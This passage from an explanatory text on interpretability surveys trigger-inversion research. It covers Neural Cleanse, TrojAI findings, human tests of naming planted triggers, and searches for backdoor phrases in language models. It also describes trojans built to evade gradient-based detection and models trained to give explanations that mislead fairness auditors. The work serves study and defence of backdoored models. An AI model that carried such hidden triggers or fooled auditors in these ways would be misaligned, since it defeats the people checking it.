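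| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574 | 0.12 |

The last column compares the lists of the 1 percent of neurons most important for each trigger. It gives the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list.

In the first four networks, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the planted square. In the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked different, although it still sent more than 97.5 percent of images to t. Wang and colleagues think that planting these two trojans also affected other neurons, so that many patterns besides the trigger could produce t, and the search found the smallest of them.

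This affected attempts to repair Trojan Square, a network with a planted trigger. Switching off 30 percent of the neurons, starting with those the recovered patch activated most, cut that patch's success rate to 10.1 percent, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3 percent of the time. Retraining the network on correctly labelled images that contained the recovered patch reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7 percent, but retraining on clean images alone reduced it to 10.9 percent.

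The recovered patch is a true finding about the model, since it does produce t. But it would be the wrong explanation for why the network misclassified an image containing the planted square. A targeted attack finds an easy way to reach t, which may differ from how the model reached t on that image.

The method has several other known failures:

- **Large triggers.** On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 needed a mask about as big as those of the clean classes, so it no longer stood out.
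- **Many trojans.** With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes infected, small masks were too common to count as outliers. The search still recovered the right patches, so only the outlier rule failed.
- **Several triggers for one class.** Wang and colleagues planted nine squares in different positions, all leading to the same class. One run found only one of them, though three rounds of search and repair disabled all nine.
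- **Triggers that work on only one source class.** The program then has to search every pair of classes, which means 1,806 searches for the traffic signs instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully on a single MNIST network.

Later work has improved this kind of search, which researchers call trigger inversion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research program, and calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions. Some of the improved methods make assumptions about what a trigger looks like. One favours patches with few separate pieces, and another allows only polygons. These assumptions help when planted triggers have those shapes, but nobody knows in advance what shape a model's own shortcuts will take.

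The program also found "natural trojans", associations that nobody planted, such as one between cows and grassy backgrounds. They cause false alarms for a security team looking for sabotage. One TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, filters them out by checking whether a patch works through the same internal differences that normally separate the two classes. For someone who wants an explanation, though, a natural trojan is a correct answer, because grass does move the model toward "cow". Some of the 23 innocent faces that Neural Cleanse flagged may have been correct answers too.

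### Testing a guess with a natural object

A person may still misinterpret a patch. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, added a step that can show that an interpretation is wrong. They attacked an ImageNet ResNet50 by altering the internal values of an image generator rather than the pixels directly, so their patches contained shapes and textures that a person could describe. Each patch covered a sixteenth of the image and had to make the classifier choose the target class in many photographs and at random positions.

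The patches that changed the network's classification from "bee" to "fly" contained colored circles. Casper and colleagues guessed that the network classifies a bee with colorful balls as a fly, so they pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55 percent confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97 percent confidence.

The test with the pasted photograph does not use the generator, so its result is evidence about the classifier alone, like the photographs of a frown that Jeanneret and colleagues took. The result also fits the contrastive view of explanation. The patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies, so the features that lead to "fly" depend on the starting class.

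The published examples probably overstate how well this works. Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural objects for most of their guesses, and their pictures show the six photographs, out of 50, in which pasting in the object most raised the score for the target class. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept. Comparing the success rate over all 50 photographs with the rate for randomly chosen objects would show how much the attack contributed.

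### Can people name the planted trigger?

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, set up a test with known answers. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50, using three types of trigger:

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | a smiley face produces "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | a jaguar pattern produces "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82–100% |
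| Object already in the photograph | a fork produces "cicada" | 31–43% |

Nine methods then generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger, without access to any image that contained it. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. People picked the right trigger at most half the time with every method, and feature-level attacks were among the best. TABOR, a successor to Neural Cleanse with extra constraints on the patch, showed no convincing sign of success, and no method reliably revealed the styles.

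These rates are probably higher than an engineer could expect in practice, because someone examining a real model doesn't have a list of eight options that includes the answer. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

They gave 16 attribution methods the easier task of highlighting the trigger patch in an image that already contained it. Most of the methods, including integrated gradients, LRP and LIME, struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, beat it consistently. The test didn't include Greedy-AS or any other attack limited to a set of features, though it would suit them well, because an attack that aims to restore the image's correct class should need the smallest change if it alters the patch.

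*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition on the same network. The rate to beat was 49 percent, and one team beat it by training a generator to produce targeted patches. Five teams also tried to name four secret triggers, all natural objects, without a list of options. Two teams named all four, and 15 of the 20 guesses were correct. One wrong guess was "boxing gloves" for a trojan that led to "punching bag". The planted trigger was a potted plant, although the network may well use boxing gloves as a feature for that class.

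Both teams that named every trigger compared the network with a clean one, which helped them discard ordinary features of the target class. Someone explaining a model in normal use rarely has a clean copy. The style triggers also remained hard to identify, so a reported feature set is least trustworthy when the real cause is spread over the whole image.

### Planting the cause with an attack

A tester can also create a known cause for a prediction by altering a single image, without changing the model. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) limited a targeted attack to one region of a photograph, much as the freeing test does, until the network labelled the image "wolf spider". In one example, noise in a single blossom changed the label from "flower". They made 608 altered images from 112 of their own photographs. Because everything outside the chosen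 region stayed the same, the changes inside it must account for the difference between the two predictions.

They then checked how well three existing explanation methods located the region. These were LIME, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Each method's score was the number of pixels in both its explanation and the region, divided by the number in either. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each image. LIME's average rank was 1.36, guided backpropagation's was 2.06 and the plain gradient's was 2.58. All three did clearly better than random pixels. LIME may have had some advantage because it highlights whole segments of an image and the attacked regions were also segments, though a different program had drawn them.

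The three methods explain why the network predicted "wolf spider", while the altered region explains why it predicted "wolf spider" rather than "flower". Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that pixels outside that region can support both labels, so highlighting them isn't necessarily a mistake. A targeted attack back toward "flower" would also explain the choice between the two labels, but it would have an unfair advantage because it could simply reverse a change that a similar attack had made.

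### Planted phrases in language models

Searching for triggers is harder in text because text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), with no small steps between them. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens, or 27 trillion for three tokens. Their program starts from a list of promising single tokens and adds others one at a time. It also avoids candidates whose internal representations in the network resemble those of ordinary examples of the target class. Without this step, a search for a trigger that makes the model classify reviews as positive might return an ordinary positive word such as "excellent".

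Like greedy selection of pixels, adding tokens one at a time can miss a combination whose parts do nothing alone.

Two papers from 2026 report tests of a related search, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which suppresses the ordinary features of the target class. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), rival methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but did much worse than CSO on "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares CSO with a baseline method on four models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The ranges cover the different models and datasets:

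| Planted trigger | Recovered by CSO | Recovered by the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 24–30 of 30 | 7–19 of 30 |
| "Briefly" | 14–19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The paper describes these as numbers of runs, but the totals rise with trigger length (10 for one token, 20 for two and 30 for three), so they may count tokens. If so, 24 of 30 could mean as few as four complete phrases in ten runs.

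Requiring an exact match with the planted trigger may be too strict. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the harmful behavior. A search that returns one of these words instead of the trigger has still found something the model responds to, as Neural Cleanse did in Trojan Square.

Some of the most successful detectors can show that a model has a trojan without identifying which inputs activate it. Reese and colleagues describe PICCOLO, which looks for words that are likely to belong to a trigger without reconstructing the whole phrase. On 3,839 text models, it had about a 90 percent chance of ranking a trojaned model as more suspicious than a clean one. BAIT, which won both of TrojAI's rounds on large language models, searches for the planted output instead of the input that causes it.

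Another scanner lets the model generate text without a prompt, in the hope of reproducing a trigger the model memorised in training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a planted trojan about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the trojan, and using that output as a prompt wouldn't have activated it. This is weak evidence against the scanner, because it covers only one trojan and comes from a paper that presents a competing method.

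Reese and colleagues still consider trojans in large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The successes so far have been with short, fixed phrases.

### When the search misses an important feature

A gradient-based attack can miss a feature the model uses if the gradient for that feature is zero. Suppose a network converts every pixel to pure black or pure white before classifying the image, with the cutoff at 0.5, and a 7 becomes a 9 when one black pixel in the gap turns white. Brightening that pixel from 0 to 0.4 doesn't change any score, so the gradient is zero. PGD therefore has no direction in which to change the pixel, and it fails at every size limit. The pixel's restricted robustness appears to be infinite, although a change of 0.51 would be enough. Trying a few large values for the pixel would reveal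 this.

Something similar can happen in real networks. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of planting trojans that still respond to their triggers but that gradient-based searches fail to find. They also describe a search for text triggers that kept getting stuck on real words that hardly activated the trojan. The designers of that search solved this by starting with a smoothed version of the problem and sharpening it in stages, much as ATOS gradually reduces σ.

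Some failed searches are easy to detect. Suppose the smallest change found that reaches t has size 0.5 when the attack may change only pixel a, and 0.9 when it may change both a and b. The second search must have missed a smaller change, since it could have left b as it was. Testers can also restart the attack from random points, run one that doesn't use gradients, or plant a trigger in a copy of the model and check that the attack finds it. But a planted trigger may be easier to find than anything the model learned from ordinary data.

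### Manipulated explanations

A model's supplier may also want its explanations to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) that someone can train a model to do this. On loan and crime data, their models looked fair to an auditor who compared how much people in different groups would have to change to get a better result. But after a slight alteration to the input, people in a favoured group could get that result with changes up to 20 times smaller.

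Each of the auditor's counterfactuals did change the prediction, but they did not show that a much smaller change would have worked from a slightly different input. The trick exploits the instability of explanations between similar inputs, so an auditor should repeat the search from slightly altered inputs and check whether the required change becomes much smaller for some groups.

*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) describes attacks in which an outsider replaces words in a sentence to change the prediction, while the explanation still gives those words little importance. Its defense works for classifiers that take a majority vote over many predictions, each made from a random subset of the words. A word's importance is proportional to the share of subsets containing it that vote for the winning class.

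The attack doesn't change the votes from subsets that contain none of the replaced words, so any votes the new class gains must come from subsets that contain at least one. This raises the importance of the replaced words. Wang and Jia derive a guarantee from this for attacks that change only a few words, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary network that makes a single prediction from the whole input.

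### Changing the prediction or changing the outcome

Even a correct feature set can mislead someone who reads it as advice. Suppose a bank's model adds up points and approves a loan at 70:

points = income in thousands of dollars + 2 · years in current job + 10 · number of savings accounts

An applicant earns $40,000, has been in her job for six years and has one savings account, so she scores 62 points and is refused. Either an income of $48,000 or a second savings account would have been enough for approval. An attack finds the first if it may change only her income, and the second if it may change only the number of accounts.

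She finds a new job that pays $48,000 and applies again. She now has zero years in her current job, so her score is 58 points and she is further from approval than before. The attack changed only her income, but she couldn't raise her income without also changing her time in the job.

If she keeps her old job and opens a second savings account, she gets 72 points and the loan, but she has the same money as before and is no more able to repay it. Past customers with several accounts may have repaid more reliably because they had more savings, and the number of accounts was only a sign of that. If the bank told every refused applicant to open another account, the number of accounts would no longer be a useful sign of savings. A model trained on the new customers would probably give it less weight, and the advice would stop working.

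A planted-cause test can't reveal this problem, because the model does use the number of accounts. To find out whether a second account helps people repay, the bank would have to study its borrowers instead of its model. For example, it could offer a second account to a random half of them and compare how many in each half repay.
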